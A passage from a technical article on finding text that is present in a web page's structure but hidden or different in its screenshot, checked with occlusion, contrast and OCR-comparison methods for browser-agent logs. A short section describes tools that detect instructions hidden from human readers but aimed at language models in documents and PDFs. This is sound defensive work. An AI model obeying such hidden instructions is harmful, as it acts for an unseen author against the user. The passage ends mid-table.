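The rule is strict because the browser works from boxes and doesn't examine the finished image. The *IntersectionObserver V2* slides rule out "pixel readbacks", which means copying the drawn pixels back for inspection, because the test has to be fast. They propose going through Chromium's list of drawing instructions and treating every shape as a rectangle. Rounded corners count as square, and anything with an opacity above zero counts as covering what is beneath it. A word just outside the curved corner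 of a chat button can therefore lose its guarantee even though it is fully legible. W3C had already listed pixel-accurate information as a non-goal of the original interface, since some browser designs make it hard to obtain efficiently.

Even this box-based calculation takes a lot of computation, so the script has to set a minimum delay of at least 100 milliseconds between notifications for each element, and web.dev advises developers to use the longest delay they can tolerate. The delay widens the logger's capture gap. If the cookie banner slides into place just after a notification, the delivery date's latest `isVisible` value may still be true when the logger takes the screenshot. Each notification includes the time the browser recorded the intersection. If the logger saves this time, it can be used in a later check to work out how old the result was.

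Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome since version 74 (April 2019) and Edge since version 79 (January 2020), but none in Firefox or Safari. MDN's *IntersectionObserver* labels the feature experimental. web.dev's sample code sets `isVisible` to true when the browser doesn't supply a value, which is reasonable for an advertisement that must keep working in older browsers. In a logger, the same code would record every covered element in Firefox or Safari as visible, so developers who reuse it should change that line to treat a missing value as undecided.

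As in the discussion of `checkVisibility()`, the interface's documentation treats "visible" as the positive result, so what it calls a false positive is a false negative in a check for hidden text, and vice versa.

| Error | Name in the interface's documents | Effect on a check for hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| `isVisible` is true for covered text | False positive, never permitted | A miss |
| `isVisible` is false for text in plain view | False negative, permitted | A false positive, if the check flags every element without a guarantee |

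The strict rule is therefore good at preventing misses. But a checker that flagged every element whose `isVisible` is false would wrongly flag every slightly transparent heading and every label close to a rounded button.

### Shown, hidden or undecided

`checkVisibility()`, the style-based test, makes the opposite trade, since its "hidden" results are nearly always right for the element itself but its "visible" results often aren't. Each test is reliable in one direction, so a checker can accept the reliable answer from each and leave everything else open:

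1. If the style-based test returns "hidden", the text is hidden.
2. If `isVisible` is true and the whole element lies inside the window, the text is shown.
3. If neither applies, the result is undecided.

Here is how the scheme works for the order page, together with two other elements that a real page might contain.

| Element | Style-based test | `isVisible` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order total | Visible | True | Shown |
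| Fine print at 5% opacity | Visible | False | Undecided |
| Delivery date under the banner | Visible | False | Undecided |
| Payment button | Visible | True | Shown |
| Price chart | Visible | True | Shown |
| Text in a menu closed with `display: none` | Hidden | False | Hidden |
| Heading at 99% opacity | Visible | False | Undecided |

The two tests should never return "hidden" and true for the same element at the same moment. If a log contains that combination, the page probably changed between the two readings, and the checker should return "undecided".

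The undecided group needs further tests because it contains both of the order page's hidden texts and a readable heading. Multiplying the opacities separates the fine print from the heading. For the delivery date, the paint-order calculation finds an opaque banner over the whole box, which changes the result to "hidden". The checker needs to run these extra tests only on elements that the first two tests left undecided. If an element is still undecided, for example because a partly transparent picture covers it, the checker can look for its text in the screenshot.

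A result of "shown" describes the element's box, but the text inside can still be unreadable. `isVisible` doesn't check text colour, so white letters on a white panel can pass. Like the style tests, it also doesn't confirm that the screenshot shows the same words as the DOM.

The missing guarantee matters most on pages where the designer has applied an effect high in the tree. A filter on a container that holds the whole page makes `isVisible` false for everything in it, so the scheme depends entirely on the slower tests.

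### Box overlap and visible overlap

Research on web page layout gives some evidence of how often overlapping boxes hide something. Many pages use responsive design, which rearranges the page to fit the width of the window, and this sometimes goes wrong. *Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages without an Explicit Oracle* (Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2017) describes ReDeCheck, a tool that finds these failures from the DOM alone.

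ReDeCheck loads a page at a range of window widths, typically from 320 to 1,400 pixels, and reads the bounding box of each element. It builds a graph of which elements contain, overlap or sit beside one another at each width. If two boxes are separate in a wide window but overlap in a narrower one, it reports a collision. It doesn't report elements that overlap at every width, since the designer probably intended the overlap. It also reports other faults, such as elements that stick out of their containers or the page. Walsh and colleagues ran it on 26 live pages and found 33 distinct failures on 16 of them.

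Many of ReDeCheck's reports described overlaps that nobody could see. Two boxes may overlap only at their margins, where both are transparent or have the same colour as the page. Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2019), in *Automatic Visual Verification of Layout Failures in Responsively Designed Web Pages*, examined 117 of the tool's reports of collisions or protrusions, from 20 pages. In an earlier manual analysis, people had judged that 83 of these (71%) had no visible effect, including 24 of the 31 collisions. ReDeCheck had already filtered out overlaps that were present at every width, so these figures don't give a rate for all overlapping boxes on a page, but they do show that an overlap between boxes is weak evidence of an overlap that a person would notice.

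Althomali and colleagues built a tool called Viser to make this judgement automatically. For a collision, it finds the rectangle where the two boxes intersect and takes three pictures of that area:

1. With both elements made transparent
2. With the rear element restored
3. With both elements restored

Viser hides elements by changing their opacity because deleting them would make the browser rearrange the rest of the page. It classifies a collision as visible if the second and third pictures both differ from the first. Under this rule, an empty box in front of a painted one counts as a visible collision, even though restoring the empty box changes no pixels. A checker for covered text would do better to compare the second picture with the third.

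At the narrowest width in each report, Viser agreed with the manual analysis on 102 of the 117 reports, or 87.2%. The often-quoted total of 28 differences also counts tests at the middle and the widest point of each report's range of widths, which added six and seven differences. Some of those 13 arose because the manual analysis gave a single verdict for the whole range, although the failure was visible in a narrow window and not in a wider one.

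Of the 15 disagreements at the narrowest width, seven involved a real change in the pixels that was too small for most people to notice. In two of those, the change amounted to two pixels. In two other cases, ReDeCheck had named the wrong elements, so Viser examined the wrong thing. Viser was mistaken in three cases, all of which involved content sticking out of the page. The last three were false positives by ReDeCheck, because the element did not stick out of its container even according to the DOM, but the people had labelled them as real but invisible overlaps. Most of the disagreements were therefore not clear errors by Viser, and whether the seven tiny changes count depends on how large a difference has to be.

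Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2021), in *Automated visual classification of DOM-based presentation failure reports for responsive web pages*, extended the tool and renamed it Verve. Verve also covers layout failures where elements wrap onto a new line and those that appear at only a few window widths. It checks the second kind by comparing the colours of image regions. It also rechecks the DOM before taking screenshots, and discards reports about elements that have no size or that scrolling can't reach. The evaluation covered 469 reports from 45 pages, 20 of them new.

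For collisions and protrusions, Verve's results matched human judgments on 86.3% of the reports from the old pages and 91.8% of those from the new ones. However, people judged 63 of the 73 reports from the new pages to have no visible effect, so a program that labeled every report "not visible" would have scored 86.3% there, compared with 71% on the old pages. Verve's advantage over such a program was therefore smaller on the new pages. In all six disagreements on the new pages, Verve reported a visible overlap where the human judge saw none, which would be a false positive in a checker. For wrapped elements, agreement fell from 78.6% on the old pages to 35.3% on the new ones, mostly because ReDeCheck had misidentified rows of elements or reported wrapping that looked acceptable. A correction made after the results were in raised the new-page figure to 64.7%.

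Viser took an average of 0.91 seconds per report and Verve took 4.08 seconds, excluding page load time. Verve pauses for 200 milliseconds after each change of opacity, scroll or resize. Without the pauses, its average fell to 2.24 seconds, but it classified three reports differently, partly because it sometimes took a picture before an element had finished turning transparent. At 4.08 seconds each, checking 30 undecided elements in one step of an agent session would take about two minutes. Verve also changes the live page while it runs, which could disturb the session, so it is better suited to a separate copy of the page or to a sample of steps.

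### Finding display faults from pixels alone

Other research worked without the structured record. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Nighthawk*, trained a neural network to find display faults in Android screenshots and draw a box around each one. The faults included overlapping text, missing images, the word "NULL" instead of a value, and one component covering another. Nighthawk is now mainly of historical interest, but its results show what a screenshot can and can't reveal about occlusion.

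In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues tried to find faults from the structure alone. On 100 screenshots, half of them faulty, they counted any two components with intersecting coordinates as occlusion. They used similar rules for overlapping text and null values. Precision (the share of reports that were correct) was 0.32, and recall (the share of faults found) was 0.36. A rule that reported a fault on every screenshot would have had a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Toolbars and dialogs caused many of the errors because they float over other components by design. The structure files also lacked font sizes, so the rules couldn't detect text too large for its box.

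To train the network, Liu and colleagues made faulty screenshots from clean ones. For occlusion, they pasted a block of the background colour over the upper or lower part of a randomly chosen component. They then tested the network on real screenshots from a service in which paid testers try out apps. For occlusion, it had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.735, the lowest results of the four kinds of fault. They attribute this to such faults being varied and small, since the covered area might be only a tenth of the component.

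Half of the test screenshots were faulty, which is far more than usual. Liu and colleagues found display faults of any kind in 18 (1.3%) of 1,432 screenshots from Rico, the public Android collection. Precision would be much lower on a set with so few faulty screenshots.

The network also depends on visible damage, such as a word with its lower half missing. A banner that covered only part of the delivery date would cause such damage, but the banner on the order page covers the whole date and leaves no damaged text visible.

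## Contrast and legibility

Text can pass the tests for size, position and occlusion and still be invisible because it is almost the same colour as the background. A contrast test compares the colours that appear on the screen, so it can catch this whether the cause is low opacity, as in the order page's fine print, or a very pale text colour.

### The contrast ratio

Contrast tools mostly use the formulas in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible web pages. The formulas start from a colour's relative luminance, which is its brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives it as:

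L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B

To find R, G and B, a tool divides each of the colour's stored values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255. It then converts each result c as follows:

- If c ≤ 0.04045, the converted value is c / 12.92.
- Otherwise, it is ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

Older code often uses 0.03928 instead of 0.04045. W3C corrected the constant in May 2021 and notes that the change has no practical effect. For 8-bit colours, no stored value falls between the two constants, because 10/255 is 0.0392 and 11/255 is 0.0431.

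If L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, the contrast ratio is:

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

The contrast ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black and white. WCAG's middle level, AA, requires 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text. Deque University's *Elements must meet minimum color contrast ratio thresholds* defines large text as at least 24 pixels, or 19 pixels in bold.

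Mid-grey text (#777) on a white page has a value of 119 in each channel, so c is 0.467 and the converted value is 0.1845. The three weights add up to 1, so the luminance is also 0.1845. The contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48:1, which fails the test for ordinary text by 0.02, although most people can read the text without difficulty.

Black text at 5% opacity on the same page is practically invisible. The browser mixes 5% black with 95% white, which gives each channel a value of 242 and the resulting color a luminance of 0.888. The contrast ratio is therefore 1.05 / 0.938, or about 1.12:1.

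| Text on a white page | Colour on the screen | Contrast ratio | Result at 4.5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | #000000 | 21:1 | Pass |
| Grey, #767676 | #767676 | 4.54:1 | Pass |
| Grey, #777 | #777777 | 4.48:1 | Fail |
| Black at 50% opacity | #808080 | 3.95:1 | Fail |
| Black at 10% opacity | #E6E6E6 | 1.25:1 | Fail |
| Black at 5% opacity | #F2F2F2 | 1.12:1 | Fail |
| White | #FFFFFF | 1:1 | Fail |

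Text in #777 on white fails the 4.5:1 threshold, as white on white does, while a visually indistinguishable grey passes. This makes sense for accessibility, which aims to leave a margin for people with low vision. A consistency check needs to determine whether somebody looking at the screenshot would have missed the text altogether. If the renewal sentence were in #777, a reader of the screenshot and a reader of the DOM would both know that the order renews, so a flag would be a false positive.

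The threshold for "not shown" therefore has to be much closer to 1:1. WCAG doesn't set one, so a checker's developers would have to choose it by asking people to read samples of faint text. They might start by treating text below 1.2:1 as probably hidden, text above 3:1 as probably shown, and anything in between as undecided.

### How much text fails at 4.5:1

WebAIM surveys the home pages of the top million websites every year. In the 2026 survey, 83.9% of them had low-contrast text, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* and A11y News' *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*. The figure was 79.1% a year earlier, when WebAIM (2025) counted an average of 29.6 instances per page.

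A checker that treated 4.5:1 as the limit of visibility would report hidden text on about five in six home pages. If it tested a whole page at each step of a 50-step session, and each page matched the 2025 average for home pages, it would raise about 1,480 flags. Real sessions include many other kinds of pages, so this is only a rough estimate.

The survey counts text below the WCAG thresholds but doesn't separate slightly pale text from invisible text. In *Colour Contrast on the Web*, Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez (2026) extracted 4,327 distinct pairs of text and background colours from the CSS of 240 archived home pages and found that 1,771 (40.9%) failed at 4.5:1. They write that many of the failing pairs are near the threshold, which suggests that much of this text is readable, but they don't report the full distribution.

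The audit also shows how easily a tool can get the background colour wrong. Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez worked from the saved HTML without rendering it or fetching external stylesheets. When a rule set only a text colour, they assumed a white background, and when it set only a background colour, they assumed black text. Seven of the ten lowest-scoring sites listed had a worst ratio of exactly 1.0:1. Some of these sites may have had invisible text, but white text on a dark banner whose colour came from another rule would produce the same ratio. A session log that holds only an element's own colours has the same weakness.

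### Finding the background colour

Searching an element's ancestors for a background colour, as a simple style check does, isn't always enough. In Mozilla's *Calculate contrast for text against the closest background color*, developers first chose this method for a Firefox tool and then noted that they also had to account for gradients and images. A more careful tool works through the elements that lie under the text on the screen, whether or not they are its ancestors:

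1. List the elements beneath the text at its position, using the paint order.
2. Go down the list to the first element with an opaque background colour.
3. Blend any partly transparent backgrounds onto that colour, from the lowest to the highest.
4. If the text itself is partly transparent, blend its colour onto the result.
5. Calculate the contrast ratio.

Blending, often called alpha blending, works on each colour channel separately. If the upper colour has opacity α, the result is α × upper + (1 − α) × lower.

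Suppose the order page is white and has white text in a panel whose background is black at 50% opacity. The panel renders as 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 255, or about 128 in each channel, so the text has a contrast ratio of 3.95:1. A tool that ignored the panel would calculate 1:1 and report invisible text, while one that ignored only the panel's transparency would calculate 21:1.

When the styles don't give a single background colour, the best-known tool for this test, axe-core, returns "incomplete", which corresponds to "undecided" in a consistency check. axe-core is an open-source accessibility checker from the company Deque. According to Deque University, these are among the conditions that make the colours hard to determine:

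- The background is a gradient or an image.
- A pseudo-element or a border supplies the background colour.
- Another element overlaps the text.
- A stylesheet has moved the element outside the window.

An accessibility tester resolves an incomplete result by eye. Accessibility Insights' *color-contrast* advises testers to measure the part of a gradient or image where the contrast looks lowest.

axe-core also returns "incomplete" when the two colours are identical. mrec (2025), in *text-shadow and accessibility checking*, noticed the effect in Lighthouse, a page-auditing tool built into Chromium-based browsers that uses axe-core. Lighthouse raised no objection to text in exactly the background colour. mrec guessed that this might be deliberate, because web authors have used matching colours to hide text from most visitors while leaving it available to screen readers.

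A 1:1 ratio is the strongest sign of structure-only text that a contrast test can produce. Because axe-core reports this ratio as incomplete, a checker built on it must read incomplete results as well as violations. It must also keep the reason for each result, since a 1:1 ratio suggests hidden text, while an overlap requires an occlusion test. The axe-core contrast rule skips text inside disabled buttons, so a checker that relied on it alone could miss a faint label there.

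### How reliable axe-core's results are

Deque claims in the *axe-core* README that the tool "returns zero false positives (bugs notwithstanding)". This describes a design policy, not a measured error rate. The tool reports a violation only when the result is certain and otherwise returns "incomplete". The claim also refers only to violations of accessibility rules. axe-core is right to report #777 text as a violation, but a consistency check that interpreted that report as "text not shown" would be wrong.

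The project's own records contain errors of both kinds. Issue 4629 in its tracker, *color-contrast false negative with nested combination of stacking contexts* (dbjorge, October 2024), describes a customer's page where axe-core calculated the wrong stacking order. The tool treated the text as overlapped by another element and returned "incomplete", although it had enough information to report a violation. This miss doesn't contradict the claim about false positives, but a tool that puts elements in the wrong order can also blend the wrong colours.

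axe-core's *Color-contrast should skip elements behind a non-native modal backdrop* describes an unwanted violation. When a page opens a dialog with HTML's own dialog element, axe-core doesn't test the text behind the dimming layer. When a script builds a similar dialog from other elements, axe-core tests the dimmed text and fails it for low contrast. A consistency checker would see this often, since web pages are full of scripted dialogs and cookie notices. Readers of the screenshot can often still make out the dimmed text, and they understand why it is dim.

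Deque's *axe-core 4.11.1* lists fixes for "a number of false positives", though its summary doesn't specify how many involved contrast, and for an edge case where the contrast rule skipped a page. Deque's *axe-core 4.8.0* lists corrections to how the contrast rule handles positioned elements, shadows that imitate outlines, and zero-width characters. According to NewReleases' *github dequelabs/axe-core v4.5.2*, that version fixed a failure to report contrast violations after a page had scrolled. This fault matters more for browser agents because they scroll often.

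These records don't give a rate because they leave out the number of correct results. They are a good reason to save the tool's version number with each log, since two versions can give different results for the same page.

### The text-removal test

Another way to find the background is to make the text transparent and look at what is behind it. In 2018, Firefox's accessibility tools could handle only text whose colours came from the element itself or its ancestors. In *Improve how color contrast ratio indicator works in accessibility highlighter*, yzen proposed taking two images of the same area, one with the text as usual and one with its colour and shadow transparent. Firefox adopted the method in version 65. Its code compares the images to find the background's colour, or its lightest and darkest colours if it varies, then calculates their contrast with the text colour specified in the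 stylesheet.

The script *screenshot-contrast.mjs* applies the same idea to ordinary screenshots:

1. Take a screenshot of the area around an element.
2. Make the element's text transparent, remove its shadow, and take another screenshot of the same area.
3. Restore the text.
4. Compare the screenshots pixel by pixel, adding up the differences in the colour channels. If the total for a pixel is at least 10, count it as part of the text.
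5. Calculate the contrast ratio at each text pixel, using the later screenshot for the background colour.
6. Report low contrast if the 10th percentile of these ratios is below the threshold.

The script returns no result if fewer than eight pixels changed or if the contrast is good, so its output can't distinguish clearly visible text from text that didn't appear on the page. A consistency checker should treat these cases differently. If an element contains text and removing the text changes no pixels, the text wasn't visible in that area.

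This makes the method useful for more than contrast. On the order page, making the delivery date transparent would not change the screenshot, because the cookie banner covers the date. The same is true of white text on a white background or text in a clipped panel. The checker can detect hidden text without identifying the property that hid it. However, it must limit both screenshots to the window, because the script also captures areas beyond it.

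At 5% opacity, each pixel of the fine print differs from white by 13 in each of three channels, a total of 39, so the script would count it as text. But by default the script takes the text colour from the CSS and ignores transparency, so it would compare pure black with white, calculate a contrast ratio of 21:1 and pass the renewal sentence. A setting makes it use the colour in the original screenshot instead, which gives the correct ratio of 1.12:1.

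Firefox has a similar fault. mbalfanz, in *[contrast] Contrast ratio calculation doesn't take opacity property into account*, found that Firefox gave white text an AAA rating, WCAG's highest level, even though the text was inside a container at 10% opacity. A check built on this method should therefore measure both colours from the images.

Measuring contrast from rendered colours is complicated by browsers blending the edges of letters into the background to smooth their outlines. Even black text has some edge pixels with contrast ratios close to 1:1, and small, thin letters consist largely of edges, so using a low percentile of the pixel ratios could make such text seem invisible. An accessibility audit measures the least legible part of the text, but a check for hidden text should test whether even the highest-contrast pixels are faint, so it should use a high percentile, such as the 90th.

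Green (2022), in *Removing CSS Background image for legibility an Accessibility requirement*, describes a related drawback of Firefox's checker, which doesn't show how many pixels lack contrast. A tester may therefore report a failure when only one pixel is at fault.

The method handles gradients, photographs and unusual positioning, which are the main causes of axe-core's incomplete results. It has trouble with text that the browser fills with a background image using `background-clip: text`. The text colour is already transparent, so hiding it changes nothing. yzen left this problem unsolved, and sime.vidas reports in *Accessible object picker unable to calculate contrast for elements with CSS background-clip* that Firefox displays "Unable to calculate" for such headings. The screenshot script avoids the problem by also removing the background image from headings known to use this setting.

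The test's biggest drawback is that, like Verve, it changes a live page and may take a screenshot before a colour transition has finished. According to a comment in etos-pro.ru's copy of Mozilla's code, Firefox disables some of these transitions during the measurement for this reason. Changes elsewhere on the page can also cause errors. If a video is playing behind covered text, its pixels change between the screenshots, and the test may report the text as visible.

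The comparison also takes time. yzen reported a freeze when measuring very large text (*Consider optimizing the way pixel difference is calculated for color contrast highlighter*) and named CNN's website as one where the tool struggled (*Improve performance of the accessibility highlighter*). Firefox now does the comparison in a separate thread and shrinks the images for large text. According to a comment in Mozilla's code, shrinking can change the ratio by less than 0.1 when the background isn't uniform. That hardly matters at 4.5:1, but it could matter for the fine print, whose ratio is only 1.12:1.

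A logger could save time by hiding all the text on the page at once, which takes only one extra screenshot per step. However, the checker then cannot match a changed pixel to a particular element. If some of the cookie banner's text lies directly over the delivery date, hiding both changes the pixels in the date's box, and the checker would wrongly count the date as shown. To avoid this error, it would have to test overlapping texts one at a time.

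Like the text-removal test, axe-core's contrast rule can't run on a saved log alone. Deque warns that the rule doesn't work in JSDOM, a program that imitates a browser's DOM without drawing the page. So a logger must run these tests during the session, or a checker must re-render the saved page and run them later.

### Contrast and legibility

Legibility is whether a reader can make out the words, and it depends on more than contrast. A huge heading at 1.5:1 may be easier to read than a footnote at 4.5:1 in 5-pixel type. WCAG's contrast formula doesn't include size or weight, which affect only whether the 4.5:1 or 3:1 threshold applies. Quorum's *Luminance and Color Contrast* covers the WCAG formula, its limitations, and an alternative called the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm.

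Shadows can make text legible when its colour almost matches the background. In one of mrec's examples, pale grey text on pale blue has a contrast ratio of only 1.02:1, lower than that of the fine print, but two blurred black shadows surround the letters. mrec estimated how much of the shadow falls where it helps and how much the blur weakens it, and calculated an effective contrast of 11.37. mrec calls the formula opinionated, and its constants come partly from personal judgement, but the example shows that low contrast between text and background doesn't prove that text is hidden. The text-removal test can handle this case if it removes the shadow along with the text and uses the rendered colours, because the shadow's dark pixels then count as part of what the reader sees.

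Shadows can also make text harder to read, as when a glow close to the text's colour blurs the edges of the letters. For text with an outline, mrec suggests calculating the contrast between the outline and the background, the letter and the background, and the letter and the outline, then using the highest of the three. A check for hidden text can follow the same rule, since one strong edge is often enough to make a word readable.

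The result also depends on the reader. Somebody with low vision may be unable to read #777 text that a colleague reads easily, and somebody auditing a log can enlarge the screenshot or raise its contrast. The fine print has a pixel value of 242 on a background of 255. If the screenshot uses lossless compression, a program can turn every 242 black and recover the renewal sentence, although OCR software that doesn't prepare the image this way may miss it. A checker should therefore save the measured contrast ratio and text size with each result, so that an auditor can apply one threshold for a person at a normal screen and another for a model that received the image file.

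## Comparing OCR output with page text

To detect the difference in the order total, a checker has to run OCR on the screenshot and compare the result with the page text, because tests of visibility, occlusion and contrast can't detect it. The comparison can also find text that exists only in pixels, such as the labels on the price chart.

### The matching procedure

1. Run OCR on the screenshot, and save each word with its bounding box and the engine's confidence score.
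2. List the DOM text that should appear in the window, with a box for each word.
3. Convert both sets of boxes to the same coordinates.
4. Normalise the case, spaces and Unicode characters in both sets of text.
5. Pair OCR words with DOM words in the same place, and compare their strings.
6. Report DOM text without a partner, OCR text without a partner, and pairs whose strings differ.

Step 2 depends on the visibility filters, because any hidden word left in the list will have no match in the screenshot. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) audited such lists by hiding each listed element in turn and checking whether the screenshot changed, much like the text-removal test for contrast. Across 240 screens with 10,571 elements, hiding an element changed nothing in 10 cases and made only a faint difference in another 79, all low-contrast text. The audit covered a chosen set of apps, so lists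 from arbitrary websites will probably contain more errors.

Step 3 is necessary because browsers give positions in CSS pixels, while a screenshot is made of device pixels. The device pixel ratio is the number of device pixels along each side of a CSS pixel, and is often 2 on high-density screens. Suppose the order page's window is 1,280 CSS pixels wide and the screenshot is 2,560 pixels wide, so the ratio is 2. If OCR finds "$59.00" in a box from (2,004, 606) to (2,112, 642), the checker divides by 2 and gets (1,002, 303) to (1,056, 321). The converted box lies inside the DOM's box for "$49.00", which runs from (1,000, 300) to (1,060, 324).

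Calculating the ratio from the saved image's width is safer than relying on the browser's value, because other software may have resized the screenshot. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a browser agent with this problem. The model's API shrank screenshots from 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to about 1,440 × 810 before the model received them, so every click landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates. Han resized the images in advance and measured the ratio at runtime. On a real web page, clicks that had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels then landed within 5 pixels of them. In a consistency check, the same mistake would pair words with the wrong elements across the page. The desktop-agent tool in *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) avoids it by converting all positions to a single system of screen points before combining OCR text with accessibility elements.

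For step 4, a common choice is Unicode's NFKC normalisation, which replaces many special characters with plainer equivalents. It turns a single-character "ﬁ" into the letters "fi" and a non-breaking space into an ordinary one. It leaves curly quotation marks and long dashes alone, so the checker needs its own rules for those. NFKC can also damage numbers by converting a superscript 1 into an ordinary 1, so that a price of $49 with a footnote mark becomes "$491". The checker should keep the original string and handle superscripts before normalising.

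### Pairing words

*LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes the code for a web page from a screenshot, provides a working example of the pairing step. It compares the intended design with the page the code produces. The system first pairs elements with identical normalised text, choosing the nearest match if there are several. It then pairs the remaining elements if the intersection of their boxes is at least half the area of their union, starting with the largest overlaps. Finally, it lists unmatched elements as missing or extra.

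Matching by text first makes sense when elements may have moved. In a session log, both records describe nearly the same moment, so the same text should be in the same place, and it is better to match by position first. Suppose the order page also lists a product at $59.00 and OCR fails to read that price. A text-first rule would pair the product's price in the DOM with the order total in the screenshot. It would then report the DOM's order total, "$49.00", as missing, when in fact the two totals conflict.

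Position alone isn't enough to match OCR words to DOM text either. The cookie banner's text and the delivery date occupy the same area, so an OCR word there has two possible matches in the DOM. The checker has to compare the strings or use the paint order to choose between them.

OCR boxes fit tightly around the letters, while an element's box can be much larger. In an audit of how LiveWorkspace links visible text to HTML, Xiao and colleagues found 19-pixel-tall text linked to a 76-pixel-tall container with the same left edge, top edge and width. The intersection of those boxes is only a quarter of their union, although the text lies entirely inside the container. A better measure for this purpose is the share of the OCR word's box that falls inside the DOM text's box, which is 100% here.

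OCR engines and page structures also divide text differently. *WebPII* (2026), a benchmark for finding personal information in screenshots, compared three OCR engines and found little difference in their overall scores. It attributes the limit on all three to OCR boxes covering single words while labels cover whole fields. A checker can avoid this mismatch by measuring each DOM word with a Range, matching it to an OCR word, and joining the words into lines or fields before comparing the strings.

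With both the DOM and the accessibility tree in the log, the procedure can in principle detect all five differences on the order page.

| Element | Page text | OCR text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order total | "$49.00" | "$59.00" | Conflicting pair |
| Fine print | "This order renews every month until you cancel." | None | Page text without a partner |
| Delivery date | "Arrives Friday 16 October" | The cookie banner's words | Page text without a partner |
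| Payment button | "Pay now" in the DOM, "Submit order" in the accessibility tree | "Pay now" | Match with the DOM, conflict with the tree |
| Price chart | None | Dates and prices | OCR text without a partner |

The checker can produce the results for the fine print and the delivery date only if it keeps both in its list of expected text. If a filter has already removed them as hidden, the checker should report them from the filter's test instead.

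### Checking a single passage

Similar comparisons exist for email and documents. Spammers hide text in emails to mislead filters, a practice known as text salting, and authors can hide text in PDFs in much the same way. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that looks for hidden instructions to language models in documents. For each block of text that seems to contain an instruction, the tool:

1. Finds the smallest region of the document that contains the block
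2. Renders an image of that region
3. Runs OCR on the image
4. Calculates the difference between the OCR text and the document's text

The tool reports a hidden instruction only if the missing text overlaps with the suspicious words, so an OCR mistake elsewhere in the block doesn't cause a false positive. A browser checker can use the same approach for prices, dates and conditions, which takes less computation than comparing everything and leaves less room for error. However, because this approach starts from the page text, it can't find words that exist only in pixels.

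*CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, argues for using both embedded text and OCR output. A detector that reads only the embedded text may miss an attack in the rendered image, and one that uses only OCR may miss content hidden inside the file.

### Edit distance

OCR makes mistakes, so demanding identical strings would produce many false positives. The usual alternative is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For strings a and b, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. A program fills in a table, starting with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, using this rule:

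D(i, j) = min(D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c)

Here c is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. The last entry in the table is the distance between the whole strings. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives the normalised edit distance, which ranges from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings with nothing in common. *MobileDreamer* (2026), a system that predicts what a phone screen will show next, measures text similarity as 1 minus this value.

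A simple checker might flag any pair whose normalised distance is above a fixed threshold. These examples show why that fails:

| Page text | OCR text | Edits | Length | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Total: $49.00" | "Total: $59.00" | 1 | 13 | 0.077 | The screen shows another price |
| "Delivery by Friday 12 June" | "Delivery by Fnday l2 June" | 3 | 26 | 0.115 | OCR misread the same date |
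| "Your card was charged" | "Your card was not charged" | 4 | 25 | 0.160 | The screen says the opposite |
| "Modern lamp" | "Modem lamp" | 2 | 11 | 0.182 | OCR misread the same name |

In the delivery line, OCR misread "ri" as "n", which counts as two edits, and the digit 1 as a lower-case L. A threshold of 0.1 would flag this harmless misreading and accept the wrong price. A threshold of 0.05 would flag the wrong price, but also the other three pairs. No threshold separates the material differences from the harmless ones, because the two kinds alternate when the pairs are sorted by distance.

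Longer strings make the problem worse. A wrong digit in a 200-character paragraph gives a distance of only 0.005, even though it can change the price just as much.

### Exact rules for numbers, dates and names

A checker can use edit distance for ordinary prose, but it needs stricter rules where one character changes the meaning.

For numbers, the checker should extract each value with its currency or unit and compare the values. "$49" and "$49.00" are then equal, while "$49.00" and "$59.00" conflict no matter how long the surrounding sentence is. The checker needs to know the page's language because "1.299" means about 1.3 in English but can mean 1299 in German.

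Dates need similar treatment, so that "12 June 2026" and "June 12, 2026" count as the same day. Misread dates can be hard to correct. "Fnday" is two edits from "Friday", "Monday" and "Sunday", so picking the nearest weekday results in a tie. The rest of the date can help, since 12 June 2026 is a Friday.

Names have no fixed format, and changing one letter can turn the name of one person or product into another. Short words that reverse a meaning, such as "not", are also easy to change this way. The checker should require both to match exactly unless the difference looks like a known OCR error.

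Published error counts help identify OCR errors. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) attributes 41.2% of recognition failures in its tests to characters that look alike, and another 23.9% to confusion between numbers and letters. The most common mistake was reading a capital I as the digit 1, a lower-case L or a vertical bar. The engines also sometimes merged "rn" into "m".

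A checker can give substitutions between similar-looking characters a lower weight than other edits. It would then treat "Fnday" as a more likely misreading of "Friday" than of "Monday", because "ri" resembles "n". In a field that must contain a number, the checker can treat a lower-case L as a 1. But it shouldn't lower the weight for swapping one digit for another, even if they look alike, because a difference between $11 and $17 may be real. It should also be careful with product codes, which can contain both the letter O and the digit 0.

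When an exact rule finds a conflict, the checker can crop that part of the screenshot, enlarge it and read it again, preferably with another OCR engine. If the page text gives an order total of "$49.00" and both OCR readings give "$59.00", there is good reason to raise a flag. If the two readings differ, the result is "undecided". Both readings can still be wrong, because different engines may confuse the same characters. The checker can also miss a real difference if the first reading mistakes the screen's "$59.00" for "$49.00", because the rule then finds no conflict and the total isn't read again.

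### Innocent causes of mismatch

Even perfect OCR would disagree with the DOM on ordinary pages, because browsers change text as they display it.

| Cause | DOM | Screenshot | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
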